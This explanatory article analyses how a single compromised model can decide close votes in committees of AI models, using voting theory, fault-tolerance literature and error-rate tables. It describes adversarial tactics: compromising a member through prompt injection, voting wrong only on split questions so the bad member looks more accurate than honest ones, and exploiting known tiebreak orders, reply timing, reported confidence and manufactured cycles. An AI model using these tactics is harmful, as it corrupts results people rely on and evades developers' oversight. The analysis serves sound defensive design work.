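# How one compromised member can decide close votes in a committee of AI models

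## What is a committee of AI models, and what does one compromised member change?

In a committee of AI models, several models answer the same question separately, and a fixed voting rule turns their answers into one result. Developers build committees because any single model makes mistakes, and models from different makers can outvote each other's odd answers. A committee works less well if someone else controls one of the votes. That vote changes little or nothing when the other members agree, but it may decide the result when they split.

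A program sends the question to every member, each member answers without seeing the others' answers, and the program counts the votes for each answer. If two answers tie for the most votes, the program applies a tiebreak or reports that the committee has no answer.

*FACTS* (2025), a system for summarising data tables, uses about the simplest committee possible. Several different models each reply YES or NO to a draft, and the majority decides whether it goes through. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar committee for grading. It tested how well commercial AI systems read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, with three models from different companies as judges (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Experts had split each reference answer into small claims. Each judge decided separately whether a system's response contained a given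 claim, and two votes out of three determined the grade.

The researchers also checked how the panel's grades changed when they left out one of the three judges. The remaining pair matched the full panel on 78 to 89% of claims, depending on which judge they left out. On the other 11 to 22%, the pair must have disagreed, because two agreeing judges already make a majority of three, so the missing judge's vote had decided the grade. These disagreements arose among honest judges, without any attack on the panel.

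A committee can also be one model run many times. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) treats each run as a voter and discusses ensembles of 10 to 50. An adversary who controls the model controls every vote, so a single vote can be compromised on its own only if the adversary can reach one run but not the others.

In other designs, one model acts as chair and writes the final answer. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small program in which several models answer a question, review and rank each other's work, and leave the final response to a "Chairman" model, as quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025). The default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, according to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy*. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning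 in ophthalmology* (2026) used the same three stages with councils of four models on written eye cases. These councils fall outside the definition of a committee because the chair reads everything and writes the answer, with no fixed rule for turning the rankings into a result. A compromised chair can therefore change the result even when the members' rankings aren't close. Some designs are mixed. In *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), the members vote first, and a chair leads a discussion only if too few of them agree.

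### Majorities, pluralities and ties

An option has a majority when it holds more than half of the votes, or at least three in a committee of five. It has a plurality when it holds more votes than any other option. If five members vote A, A, B, C and D, then A has a plurality with two votes, but no option has a majority.

The choice between the two rules matters in working software. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers both for panels of model judges. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes the current default, under which a grade needs votes from more than half of the panel. If the program cannot read a judge's reply, that judge loses its vote, but the threshold stays the same. So if one of three judges returns an unreadable reply and the other two disagree, Inspect leaves the answer unscored. Under a plurality count, the two remaining votes would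 tie, and the grade could depend on the order of a list.

A tiebreak is the rule that picks a result when the leading options have the same number of votes. If the votes are A, A, B, B and C, an alphabetical tiebreak picks A. The judging panel in Microsoft's *Grader* settles a tied vote by the judges' average score. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the verdict "Undefined" when three judges choose three different labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) breaks ties with a hash, a fixed calculation that turns the item's number and the votes into an arbitrary-looking choice. Its nine judges tied on 11 of 1,000 items in one test with three possible labels and on 4 of 1,000 in another. These rates are low, but no member of those panels was trying to produce a tie.

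Some committees collect more than one choice from each member. A ranked ballot lists the options in order, for example B, then A, then C. A second vote is a member's next choice, which the program counts only at a later stage or to settle a tie. If the votes are again A, A, B, B and C, and the member who voted for C put B second, B wins by three votes to two once the program counts that ballot for B instead of C.

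### What the adversary controls

An adversary chooses the ballot of one member, the compromised member, and knows the full voting rule, including the tiebreak. The adversary may also know or be able to guess the other ballots, but cannot vote twice, alter another ballot or persuade the other members. The honest members report their own best judgement, which may be wrong, and the program counts every ballot correctly.

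An outsider may take control of a member by prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads), by tampering with the model, or by taking over the service that runs it. UK AISI builds defences into Inspect against submissions that contain a forged grade. Because the members of a panel usually read the same text, a forgery that fools one judge may well fool the others, so a single compromised member is the mildest form of the problem.

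*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of adversary. A "static" adversary prepares its vote without reading the honest votes of that round, while a "rushing" adversary, the worst case, reads them first. Even a static adversary changed the result of one test round, in which ten agents judged a claim about climate. Five of the eight honest agents found the evidence insufficient, and three found that it supported the claim. The two compromised agents voted "support", which tied the count at five to five, and the published tiebreak ranked "support" first. The honest minority's verdict therefore won, with a valid certificate. The researchers found the flaw only when they audited their own protocol. One compromised member can change the result in the same way when the honest members are split by a single vote.

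### What one ballot can reach

A compromised member's option set is the set of results it could produce by casting different ballots while the honest ballots stay fixed. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) uses the same idea for groups that must agree on a location, where the option set contains the places one participant could bring about given everyone else's reports. If the option set contains two or more results, the compromised member is pivotal, meaning it can change the result by changing its ballot. If the set contains only one, the member has no power over that question.

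The honest lead is the number of votes for the top option minus the number for the runner-up, counting honest ballots only. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a small election as an example. Three honest voters support Alice, two support Bob and one supports Carol, so the honest lead is one. A seventh, faulty voter supports Bob, which ties him with Alice at three votes each. The faulty voter's option set is Alice and Bob if the tiebreak favours Bob, but only Alice if it favours Alice. Carol can't win in either case, because one more vote would bring her only to two.

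The tally gives the observed lead, which is the difference in votes across all ballots, including the compromised one. Nobody outside the attack can work out the honest lead from the tally. Suppose a committee of five votes three to two for A. If the compromised member voted for B, the honest members favored A three to one. If it voted for A, they were split two to two, and the adversary decided the result.

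### Self-interested voters and Byzantine participants

Two fields study voters who do not report honestly, and each assumes a different kind of voter. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, assumes a self-interested one. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) defines manipulation as lying about one's true preferences to get a better outcome. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain this way. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains that the standard definition requires honesty to be the best policy even for a voter who knows all the other ballots, although most real voters have only beliefs about them.

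Fault-tolerant computing assumes that some machines will be faulty. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) considers a group of processors in which the working ones always communicate honestly and the faulty ones may lie. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine when a participant may behave in any way, including maliciously. A Byzantine participant doesn't need to have preferences, and its behavior may favor one particular wrong answer, any wrong answer, or no answer.

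A compromised committee member is Byzantine, so strategyproof rules offer only limited protection against it. Suppose four honest members split two and two on a yes-or-no question. A self-interested fifth voter who prefers "no" votes "no" and gets it. Majority rule is strategyproof here because lying would only hurt that voter. But a compromised member can also vote "no" and get it, even if the right answer is "yes". In Jia's work on locations, a strategyproof rule always picks the place in a voter's option set that is closest to the voter's report. The voter has no reason to lie because the rule already picks the best place in that set, but the set can still be large.

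The committee's problem is simpler in one respect than that of the processors of 1980. A faulty processor could send different values to different neighbours, and much of the theory deals with that possibility. A committee has a single count, so the compromised member casts one ballot that is the same for everyone. The textbook chapter *Consensus* calls the corresponding assumption "Safe Broadcast" and notes that it makes many tasks much simpler.

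### Three standards for a good result

Whether a compromised member has done harm depends on what the committee was supposed to provide its users. Fault-tolerance researchers have proposed several standards for this, and three are relevant here.

Honest unanimity is the least demanding standard. It requires that if all honest members choose the same option, that option is the result. *Consensus* adopts this as the minimal meaningful requirement. A stricter standard requires the result to be some honest member's choice, so an adversary can never push through an answer that no honest member gave. The strictest, which Xu and colleagues call "voting validity", requires the result to be the honest plurality, meaning the option with the most votes from honest members.

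To see how they differ, suppose four honest members vote A, A, B and C on a question that also has an option D.

- The honest plurality is A, so only A meets the strictest standard.
- A, B and C are each some honest member's choice.
- D satisfies honest unanimity, though no honest member voted for it. The honest members were not unanimous, so the standard rules nothing out.

With only two options, the two weaker standards are equivalent. If the result is "no" and no honest member chose "no", then all of them chose "yes", so the result also violates honest unanimity. With three or more options, a committee can respect honest unanimity and still return an option that only the adversary chose.

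The term "strong validity" has different meanings in the technical literature. In *On the Validity of Consensus* it means honest unanimity, whereas Xu and colleagues use it for the requirement that some honest member chose the result. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) uses it as Xu and colleagues do, and calls honest unanimity "common validity".

No rule can guarantee the honest plurality on every set of ballots once even one member may be Byzantine. The standard is still attractive because it is the only one of the three that gives weight to how many honest members chose an option. Xu and colleagues object to the middle standard because it accepts any honest member's choice, even if no other honest member chose it. None of the three standards guarantees a true answer, since honest members can be wrong together. Xu, Ounis and colleagues therefore report two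 scores for their protocol, one for agreement with the honest plurality and one for agreement with the benchmark's reference label.

### A committee of five

Suppose one member of a five-member committee is compromised. The four honest members are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely. If all five were honest and equally accurate, a majority would be right on 99.1% of yes-or-no questions. This improvement over a single member is the reason to use a committee.

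Assuming that members err independently keeps the arithmetic simple, but real models' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 items. Even if each erred 30% of the time, nine independent judges would all be wrong on only about two items in 100,000. Shared errors can hurt a committee without any adversary, and they also change how often the honest members split.

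If the four honest members make errors independently, all four are right on 65.6% of questions (0.9⁴) and all four are wrong on one in 10,000. They therefore disagree on 34.4% of yes-or-no questions, and on those questions there is no unanimous honest vote to limit which outcomes the compromised member can cause.

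## When can one vote decide a yes-or-no question?

The four honest members in the running example disagree on 34.4% of yes-or-no questions. On 29.5% of all questions they split three to one, and the larger side already has the three votes it needs. The compromised member can decide the result only when they split two to two, which happens on 4.9% of all questions, or about a seventh of those on which they disagree.

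The same reasoning covers every odd committee. Such a committee has 2k+1 members, where k is 2 for a committee of five. One member is compromised, 2k are honest, and an answer needs k+1 votes to win. If at least k+1 honest members choose the same answer, it wins whatever the compromised member does. Otherwise the honest members split evenly, with k votes on each side, and the compromised member is pivotal because either answer needs its vote to win.

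*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related guarantee for attacks on the input. Suppose an attacker can alter a question within some limit. If more than half of the models in an odd-sized committee give the same verdict on every altered version, the majority vote also gives that verdict, however the other models behave.

### How often the honest members split evenly

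Suppose each honest member is right with probability p, independently of the others. Any one pattern of k right answers and k wrong ones, such as the first k members right and the rest wrong, has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ. The number of such patterns is C(2k, k), the number of ways to choose which k of the 2k members are right. Multiplying the two gives

P(pivotal) = C(2k, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵏ.

If five members are each independently right 90% of the time, the chance that the other four split 2–2 and leave one member to decide is 6 × 0.81 × 0.01, or 4.86%. *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (Kaniovski, 2007) derives the same expression for independent voters, using the chance of a "yes" vote instead of the chance of a right one.

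| Members, one compromised | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 26.5% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 31.3% | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 27.3% | 13.6% | 0.5% |

The accuracy of the honest members matters more here than their number. A compromised member can decide the vote almost three times as often in a committee of nine whose honest members are 70% accurate as in a committee of five whose honest members are 90% accurate. Each extra pair of honest members multiplies this probability by slightly less than 4p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of each honest member. That expression equals 0.36 at 90% accuracy and 0.84 at 70%. It equals 1 when honest members guess at random, so adding more of them then lowers the probability very slowly.

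The adversary doesn't need to see the other ballots to decide a close vote. With only two answers, voting for the one it wants can never make that answer less likely to win. It can therefore cast the same vote every time, and that vote will decide the outcome whenever the other members are evenly split. This makes a static adversary as dangerous as a rushing one on yes-or-no questions.

Reading the honest ballots first does help the adversary hide the compromised member. Suppose the adversary knows the right answers and has the compromised member vote wrong only when the honest members split two to two. That member is then right on 95.1% of questions, compared with 90% for each honest member, yet the committee makes exactly as many mistakes as it would if the compromised member always voted wrong. A developer who looked for the least accurate member would pick an honest one.

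### Error rates with one member always wrong

When the compromised member votes for the wrong answer on every question, the committee is right only if at least k+1 honest members are right. In a committee of three, both honest members must be right, which happens 81% of the time (0.9²), so the committee errs on 19% of questions. In a committee of five, at least three of the four honest members must be right. All four are right on 65.6% of questions and exactly three on 29.2%, so the committee errs on 5.2%.

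| Committee, p = 0.9 | All members honest | One member always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 member | 10% | – |
| 3 members | 2.8% | 19% |
| 5 members | 0.86% | 5.2% |
| 7 members | 0.27% | 1.6% |
| 9 members | 0.09% | 0.5% |

A committee of three with one compromised member does worse than a single honest model. If each honest member is right with probability p, the committee is right with probability p², which is smaller than p unless the honest members are perfect. A committee of five with one compromised member does better than a single honest model only if each honest member is right more than about 77% of the time. For a committee of seven, the threshold is about 65%. If honest members are right 70% of the time, the compromised committee of five is right only 65.2% of the time.

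This comparison somewhat understates the committee's benefit because it assumes that the developer would have picked an honest model. If one of three models is compromised and always wrong, and the other two err 10% of the time, a developer who picks one at random can expect an error rate of 40%. The committee's error rate is 19%, less than half that. Three members are therefore a reasonable precaution for someone who can't tell which model to trust, but someone who already has a trustworthy model would do better using it alone.

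### The jury theorem

The middle column of the table illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical argument for committees that Nicolas de Condorcet made in 1785. The theorem assumes that jurors err independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under those assumptions, a majority of the jurors is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

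*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that under these assumptions, and if both answers are equally likely before the vote, no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors than majority voting. Votes from equally accurate members carry equal evidence, so the answer with more votes is more likely to be correct.

A compromised member violates the theorem's assumption that every juror does better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that a very large group is still almost certain to be right if its members are competent on average, even when many individuals are not. One bad vote in a thousand makes almost no difference. But when members differ in competence, a larger group can be less reliable than a smaller one, as the right-hand column shows. Going from one honest model to three members, one of them compromised,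 raises the error rate from 10% to 19%, and it takes two more honest members to bring it below 10%. Committees of AI models are usually small, so the result for very large groups offers them little protection.

The theorem also requires independent errors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* says that models trained on overlapping data cannot be fully independent.

### The Penrose–Banzhaf index

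Political scientists study pivotal votes under the name of voting power. Lionel Penrose proposed the first proper measure in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. Under majority rule, he wrote, a vote is decisive when "the remaining voters are equally divided upon the issue at stake" (quoted in Felsenthal and Machover, *Voting Power Measurement*). His work was largely forgotten, and in the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the main idea while criticising weighted voting in legislatures. The measure is now often named after both men.

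*L S Penrose's limit theorem*, by Lindner and Machover, defines Penrose's measure of voting power as the probability that one voter can tip the decision when all the others vote "yes" or "no" independently and with equal chances. For a committee with one compromised member, the p = 0.5 column of the first table gives this probability, which is 50% for three members and 37.5% for five. In a large committee of n equal members, the measure is close to √(2/(πn)), so it halves when the committee is four times as large. The approximation is already good for nine members, at 26.6% against an exact 27.3%.

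The index is far too high as a forecast for a committee of competent models. It gives a member of a five-member committee a 37.5% chance of being pivotal, nearly eight times the 4.9% chance when the honest members are 90% accurate. Kaniovski concluded that the measure is useful for judging a set of rules before anyone knows how the members will vote, but "cannot be used to forecast" how often a vote will decide. The index is still an upper limit for an odd committee whose honest members err independently and at the same rate. Their chance of splitting evenly depends on p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, so the compromised member is pivotal as often as the index indicates only when the honest members are guessing.

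### Even committees and fixed defaults

When a committee has an even number of members, a compromised member can instead force a tie. In a committee of four, the three honest members can't split evenly on a yes-or-no question. But if they split two to one, the compromised member can join the smaller side to make it two-two, and the tiebreak then determines the result.

Suppose again that the honest members are 90% accurate and the compromised member always votes wrong. All three honest members are right on 72.9% of questions, and the committee then gets the answer right by three votes to one. Exactly two are right on 24.3%, which produces a tie. On the remaining 2.8%, at most one honest member is right, and the committee errs under any tiebreak. The error rate therefore depends heavily on what happens to the ties:

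| Ties in a committee of four | Error rate |
|---|---|
| go the compromised member's way | 27.1% |
| go by the toss of a fair coin | 15.0% |
| go against the compromised member | 2.8% |

The last figure is what the three honest members would achieve on their own. If every tie went against the compromised member, its vote would never change the result. A developer can't write that tiebreak without knowing which member is compromised or which answer is right, but can write a fixed default, such as "a tie means no".

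Suppose the committee decides whether a piece of code is safe to run, and a tie counts as "no". If the code is unsafe and the adversary wants it approved, the compromised member needs at least two honest members to make the same mistake, so the error rate is 2.8%. If the code is safe and the adversary wants it blocked, one honest mistake is enough, and the error rate is 27.1%. Changing the default to "yes" swaps the two figures. A fixed default therefore protects against one kind of error by giving the compromised member more power to cause the other. If safe and unsafe code are equally common and the adversary attacks both, the average error rate is 15.0%, the same as when a coin flip breaks ties.

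The sociologist James Coleman distinguished these two kinds of power in 1971. As Felsenthal and Machover explain, Coleman's power to prevent action is the chance that a member's vote was decisive, given that a proposal passed. The power to initiate action is the same chance, given that the proposal failed. If all members vote at random, each member of a committee of four where a tie means "no" has a 60% power to prevent action and a 27% power to initiate it. In a committee of five under majority rule, both are 37.5%.

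A similar trade-off exists even when no classifier is compromised. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used AI to identify which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Requiring two classifiers to agree before labelling a speaker as public amounts to a committee of two with "no" as its default. One such pair had the highest precision of the combinations tested, with 93.0% of the speakers it labelled as public labelled correctly. A different pair, in which one "yes" was enough, found the largest share of the public speakers, 85.4%. A majority vote of three classifiers gave the best balance between precision and the share of public speakers found. If one classifier in the first pair were compromised, it could keep every public speaker from being labelled as public, but it could not add a false label by itself. In the second pair, a compromised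 classifier could label every speaker as public, but it could not block a correct "yes" from the other classifier.

A one-sided default makes sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Blocking safe code causes a delay, which may do much less harm than running unsafe code. Blocking by default is a bad choice if the adversary benefits from the delay, for example because the blocked code is a security fix.

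Ties are also why statements of the jury theorem usually assume an odd number of members. *An application of simple majority rule to a group* shows that the assumption isn't necessary and extends simple majority rule to even-sized committees. If a coin settles ties, adding a fourth model to three honest ones leaves the error rate at 2.8% if the new model is honest and raises it to 15.0% if it is compromised. In the running example, a fifth member is worth having mainly because it prevents ties.

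### Why majority rule gives this power to someone

One might hope that a cleverer rule for two answers would treat everyone fairly and still deny the last vote its power. A theorem from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, rules this out. Majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes and also satisfies three conditions:

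- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if every vote is reversed, the result is reversed too.
- Positive responsiveness: a change of vote towards an answer never hurts that answer, and if the result was a tie, the change breaks it.

*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) sets out May's original version, in which a member may also be indifferent and the group's result may be a tie. Suppose the honest members of a committee of five split two to two and the compromised member abstains. If every vote is reversed, there are still two on each side. By anonymity the result must stay the same, since only the names attached to the votes have changed. By neutrality the result must be reversed. A tie is the only result that is its own reverse, so the committee is tied. If the compromised member votes instead of abstaining, the side it votes for must win, by positive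 responsiveness. It therefore decides the vote under any counting method that meets these three conditions.

A developer who wants to remove this power must therefore give up one of the conditions. Giving up anonymity means giving some members' votes more weight, which helps only if those members are the honest ones. Giving up neutrality means setting a fixed default, with the one-sided protection described above. *Social Choice Theory* suggests that the presumption of innocence in a jury trial may justify such a bias. Giving up positive responsiveness means refusing to answer unless one side has more than a bare majority, as a quorum does.

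In *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018) connect the theorem with fault-tolerant computing. They also find that when one participant may be Byzantine, an honest member can no longer rely on changing its vote to break a tie. Suppose a committee of four is tied two to two and an honest member switches from "no" to "yes". Under positive responsiveness, "yes" should now win. But if the compromised member had been voting "yes", it can switch to "no" and restore the tie.

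### Does it matter who breaks an honest tie?

A natural objection is that this isn't a problem, because no honest majority loses. In an odd committee, the compromised member decides the result only when the honest members split evenly, so either answer has the support of half of them. Either answer therefore meets even the strictest of the three standards for a good result, the honest plurality.

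This is correct as a point about fair procedure, but people usually build committees of models to get right answers, and for that purpose it matters a great deal who casts the last vote. When equally accurate honest members split two to two, and neither answer was more likely at the start, their votes give no reason to prefer either answer, so new evidence is most valuable then. An honest fifth member would provide some and settle the split correctly 90% of the time. A coin would be right half the time, and a compromised member who knows the right answer can be wrong every time. The honest members would split evenly on about 49 of 1,000 questions. Over all 1,000, the committee would make about 9 errors with an honest fifth member, 28 with a coin and 52 with the compromised member.

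The adversary also chooses the compromised member's errors, while a coin's errors are random. If the committee screens code, a coin would approve about half of the unsafe programs that split the honest members evenly. The compromised member can approve all of them, or only those that the adversary wrote. Each approval would look like an ordinary three-two majority.

The objection is stronger when no answer is correct, as may be true when the committee is asked which of two drafts sounds friendlier. The committee then can't make an error in the jury theorem's sense. The remaining complaint is that one outsider settles every close question, while the honest members' evenly divided views cancel out. Whether that matters depends on the committee's purpose.

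The objection fails by its own standard when a committee has an even number of members. Suppose a committee of four has one compromised member, and the three honest members split two to one. The compromised member can create a tie by voting with the minority. If the tiebreak favors that side, the winning answer has the support of only one of the three honest members.

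## What does the tiebreaking rule add when there are three or more options?

On a yes-or-no question, a committee with an odd number of members can't tie if every member votes, so it never uses its tiebreaking rule. With three options, three members can split one-one-one and five can split two-two-one, and a compromised member can cause such splits on purpose.

If one honest member of a three-member committee chooses A and the other chooses B, the compromised member can elect either option by voting for it. It can also vote for C, which creates a three-way tie. If the tiebreak is a fixed order that puts C first, C wins even though no honest member chose it.

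If both honest members are right 90% of the time, they disagree on 18 to 19% of questions, depending on how often they give different answers when both are wrong. On all of those questions, a favourable tiebreak lets the compromised member elect an answer that neither of them chose.

Larger committees are much less exposed to this. Under plurality, the compromised member adds only one vote, so it can elect an option only if that option is level with the honest members' top choice or one vote behind it. The extra vote wins outright in the first case and creates a tie in the second, which the tiebreak then decides. An option with no honest votes can therefore win only when every honest member gives a different answer. In the running example, at least three of the four honest members would have to be wrong, which happens on only 0.37% of questions.

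### The common tiebreaks

The table shows what the compromised member can do when the two honest members of a committee of three choose A and B.

| Tiebreak | Chance of C after a vote for C | Option set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, C ahead of A and B | 100% | A, B, C |
| Fixed order, A or B ahead of C | 0% | A, B |
| Earliest answer, compromised member first | 100% | A, B, C |
| Earliest answer, honest member first | 0% | A, B |
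| Casting vote, compromised chair | 100% | A, B, C |
| Casting vote, honest chair | 0% | A, B |
| Uniform random draw | 33% | A, B, C |
| Randomly chosen ballot | 33% | A, B, C |
| No decision | 0% | A, B, no answer |

Standard software often breaks ties by a fixed order. Debian's copy of scikit-learn's *test_voting.py* checks that the machine-learning library's voting classifier picks the smaller class label in a tie. If members write their own answers and the program breaks ties alphabetically, the adversary can word its answer to sort ahead of the others.

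A developer can also adopt a tiebreak unintentionally. Python's Counter, a standard tool for tallying items, lists items with equal counts in the order they were first counted, as Hettinger (2019) recorded in *bpo-36057 Update docs and tests for ordering in collections.Counter*. A program that tallies votes with Counter and takes the top entry therefore uses the "earliest answer" tiebreak. If the program reads the members from a fixed list, the compromised member benefits only if it is near the top, but if the program counts answers as they arrive, the member only has to reply quickly.

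*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) used a two-stage vote, first within groups of similar models and then between the groups. It settled ties at random at both stages, because any fixed rule scores above or below the average depending on which answers it favours. To see how much luck was involved, the researchers compared tiebreaks with 300 arbitrary fixed rules.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested a tiebreak more harshly, by recalculating a system's accuracy with every tie going to the worst available candidate. The system selects answers by score rather than by vote. In seven of eight cases, its accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points lower than when ties went to the first candidate. Committee developers could run the same check, but it would cover only accidental ties, and a compromised member can create many more.

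Random draws are the usual baseline for breaking ties in committees of language models, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025). The study got more accurate results by using measures of each model's confidence in its answer instead. This is a sensible improvement when all members are honest, but an adversary that controls a model may also control the confidence it reports, and can then win every three-way tie by making C look certain.

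If the aim is to keep C out, the safest entry in the table is to make no decision. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this in its plurality votes by counting a tie for first place as an abstention, neither right nor wrong. The compromised member can still block an answer, which may be all the adversary wants. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* suggests that a developer could instead query more models until the tie breaks. In the committee of three, if A is right and a new honest member joins, A wins 90% of the time. This works only if the adversary doesn't control the new member too.

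Another possibility is to settle the tie by the members' second votes, which gives the compromised member a second vote as well.

### Knowing the tiebreak in advance

An adversary that wants one particular option to win a plurality vote should vote for it under any tiebreaking rule. Advance knowledge helps it mainly when that option can't win, because it can then choose between the others instead of wasting its vote.

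Knowing the tiebreak order helps an adversary more if it will accept any wrong answer. Suppose the honest members of a committee of five vote A, A, B and C, and A is right. The compromised member can tie A with B or with C. If the tiebreak is a fixed order and the adversary knows it, the attack fails only when A comes before both B and C. If A is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, the attack succeeds two times in three. An adversary that doesn't know the order must guess which wrong answer to support, and succeeds half the time. In both cases, the adversary also has to see or guess the honest ballots to know which options are one vote behind, which it doesn't need to do on yes-or-no questions.

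The next table gives the resulting error rates for the running example, assuming that the adversary sees the honest ballots and that no two honest members give the same wrong answer.

| Tiebreak in a committee of five | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, known to the adversary | 3.6% | 0% |
| Uniform random draw | 2.8% | 0% |
| Casting vote, honest chair | 2.8% | 0% |
| Casting vote, compromised chair | 5.2% | 0% |
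| No decision | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The honest chair does no better than the random draw because the adversary can see how the chair voted. When the honest members split two-one-one, the chair is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is wrong, the compromised member votes for the chair's answer, creating a two-two tie that the chair's casting vote breaks in favor of that wrong answer.

If wrong members always gave the same wrong answer, every tiebreak in the table would give an error rate of 5.2%, the same as on yes-or-no questions. When the honest members split two to two, the compromised member would make the wrong answer win three to two, so there would be no tie to break. Real models often make the same mistakes, so a better tiebreak will probably help less than the table suggests.

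The random draw also has to be unpredictable. If the program draws an order of options before the vote and the adversary can read it, the draw is no better than a fixed order. A hash has the same weakness if the adversary can calculate it and knows the other ballots.

### Ties in small electorates

*General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2015) gives two reasons not to leave out the tiebreak, as designers of voting rules sometimes do on the grounds that ties are rare. First, a tie is "generally quite likely" when there are few voters, and an election with few voters may still be important. Second, strategic voters consider only the situations in which their ballot could change the result, so how the rule handles those situations determines how they vote, even if the situations are rare. The same is true of a compromised member, and the choice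 of tiebreak also affects how hard it is for that member to compute a ballot that gets the result it wants.

Freeman and colleagues want a tiebreak to treat all options alike and all voters alike. A fixed order set from outside favors some options over others, and an order copied from one voter's preferences favors that voter because it amounts to a casting vote. They therefore study random tiebreaks, including a uniform draw among the tied options and a rule that picks a ballot at random and chooses the tied option ranked highest on it.

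A newly proposed kind of tiebreaking rule gives every ballot a tiny random change in weight, too small to overturn a real lead but almost always enough to break a tie. The version that draws these changes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) is the only rule of this kind that treats all voters equally and all options equally and meets four further conditions. One of the four is that replacing each voter with the same number of identical copies leaves every option's chances unchanged.

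These random schemes all give C a one-in-three chance in the committee of three. They differ when members rank the options. Freeman and colleagues give an example with four ballots, scored by the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

- a, b, c
- c, b, a
- b, a, c
- c, a, b

All three options have four points. Suppose the last ballot comes from a compromised member. On the three honest ballots alone, b has four points, a has three and c has two. The compromised member creates the three-way tie by ranking the options c, a, b, and this is the only ballot that gives c any chance.

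The chance that c wins depends on the tiebreak. A uniform draw elects c one time in three, the random weights about 40% of the time, and a randomly chosen ballot half the time, because c is first on two of the four ballots. A fixed order that favours c elects it every time. The uniform draw is therefore the best of the random schemes here, although Freeman and colleagues prefer the random weights for other reasons.

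Rules that eliminate options in rounds can produce ties before the final count. In another example from the same paper, three voters rank c, b, a, two rank a, b, c, and two rank b, a, c. The rule removes the option with the fewest first places, but a and b tie for fewest. Removing a makes b win, removing b makes a win, and removing both makes c win, although four of the seven voters rank c last. Freeman and colleagues recommend treating an option as tied for the win only if it would win under some way of breaking the earlier ties one at a time, which here leaves a and b.

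### Manufactured cycles

Some voting rules compare ranked options two at a time and elect the option that beats all the others. Suppose one honest member of a committee of three ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them B, C, A. Both put B above C, so no third ballot can make C beat B. But if the compromised member votes C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In this majority cycle, no option beats all the others, so the committee needs a tiebreak. If the tiebreak is a fixed order that starts with C, then C wins even though both honest members prefer B to C.

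Committees that vote on pairs in sequence can produce the same result without an explicit tiebreak. If the committee compares A with B and then the winner with C, A wins the first vote and C wins the second. Macmillan's *Review Vocabulary*, from a mathematics textbook, calls choosing the order of votes to control the winner "agenda manipulation". The compromised member doesn't have to choose the order, only know that C comes last.

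An honest member could prevent this only by misreporting its judgement. If the member who prefers A put B first, B would beat both A and C. Macmillan uses the same kind of switch to prove that any voting rule is open to manipulation if it picks a single winner from this three-voter cycle and elects the option that beats all others whenever there is one. Whichever option wins the cycle, one voter ranks it last and can get a better result by changing its ballot.

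### Fixed order or random draw?

Bailey and Tovey (2024), in *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections*, compared a publicly known fixed order with a uniform random draw as ways to break ties. In their model, all voters are strategic but lie no more than they need to. They measured the damage by the "price of anarchy", the worst-case ratio of the true support for the option that would win under honest voting to the true support for the option that wins under strategic voting. They rescaled this ratio so that 1 means no damage and the worst possible value equals the number of options.

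They tested plurality and majority judgment, in which voters grade every option and the highest median grade wins. With three options, and five possible grades under majority judgment, their formulas give these values:

| Voting rule | Fixed order | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Majority judgment | 2.50 | 1.67 |

So neither tiebreak is always better. The random draw does more damage under plurality and less under majority judgment. (The paper's abstract states these two results the wrong way round, but its theorems and its conclusion agree.)

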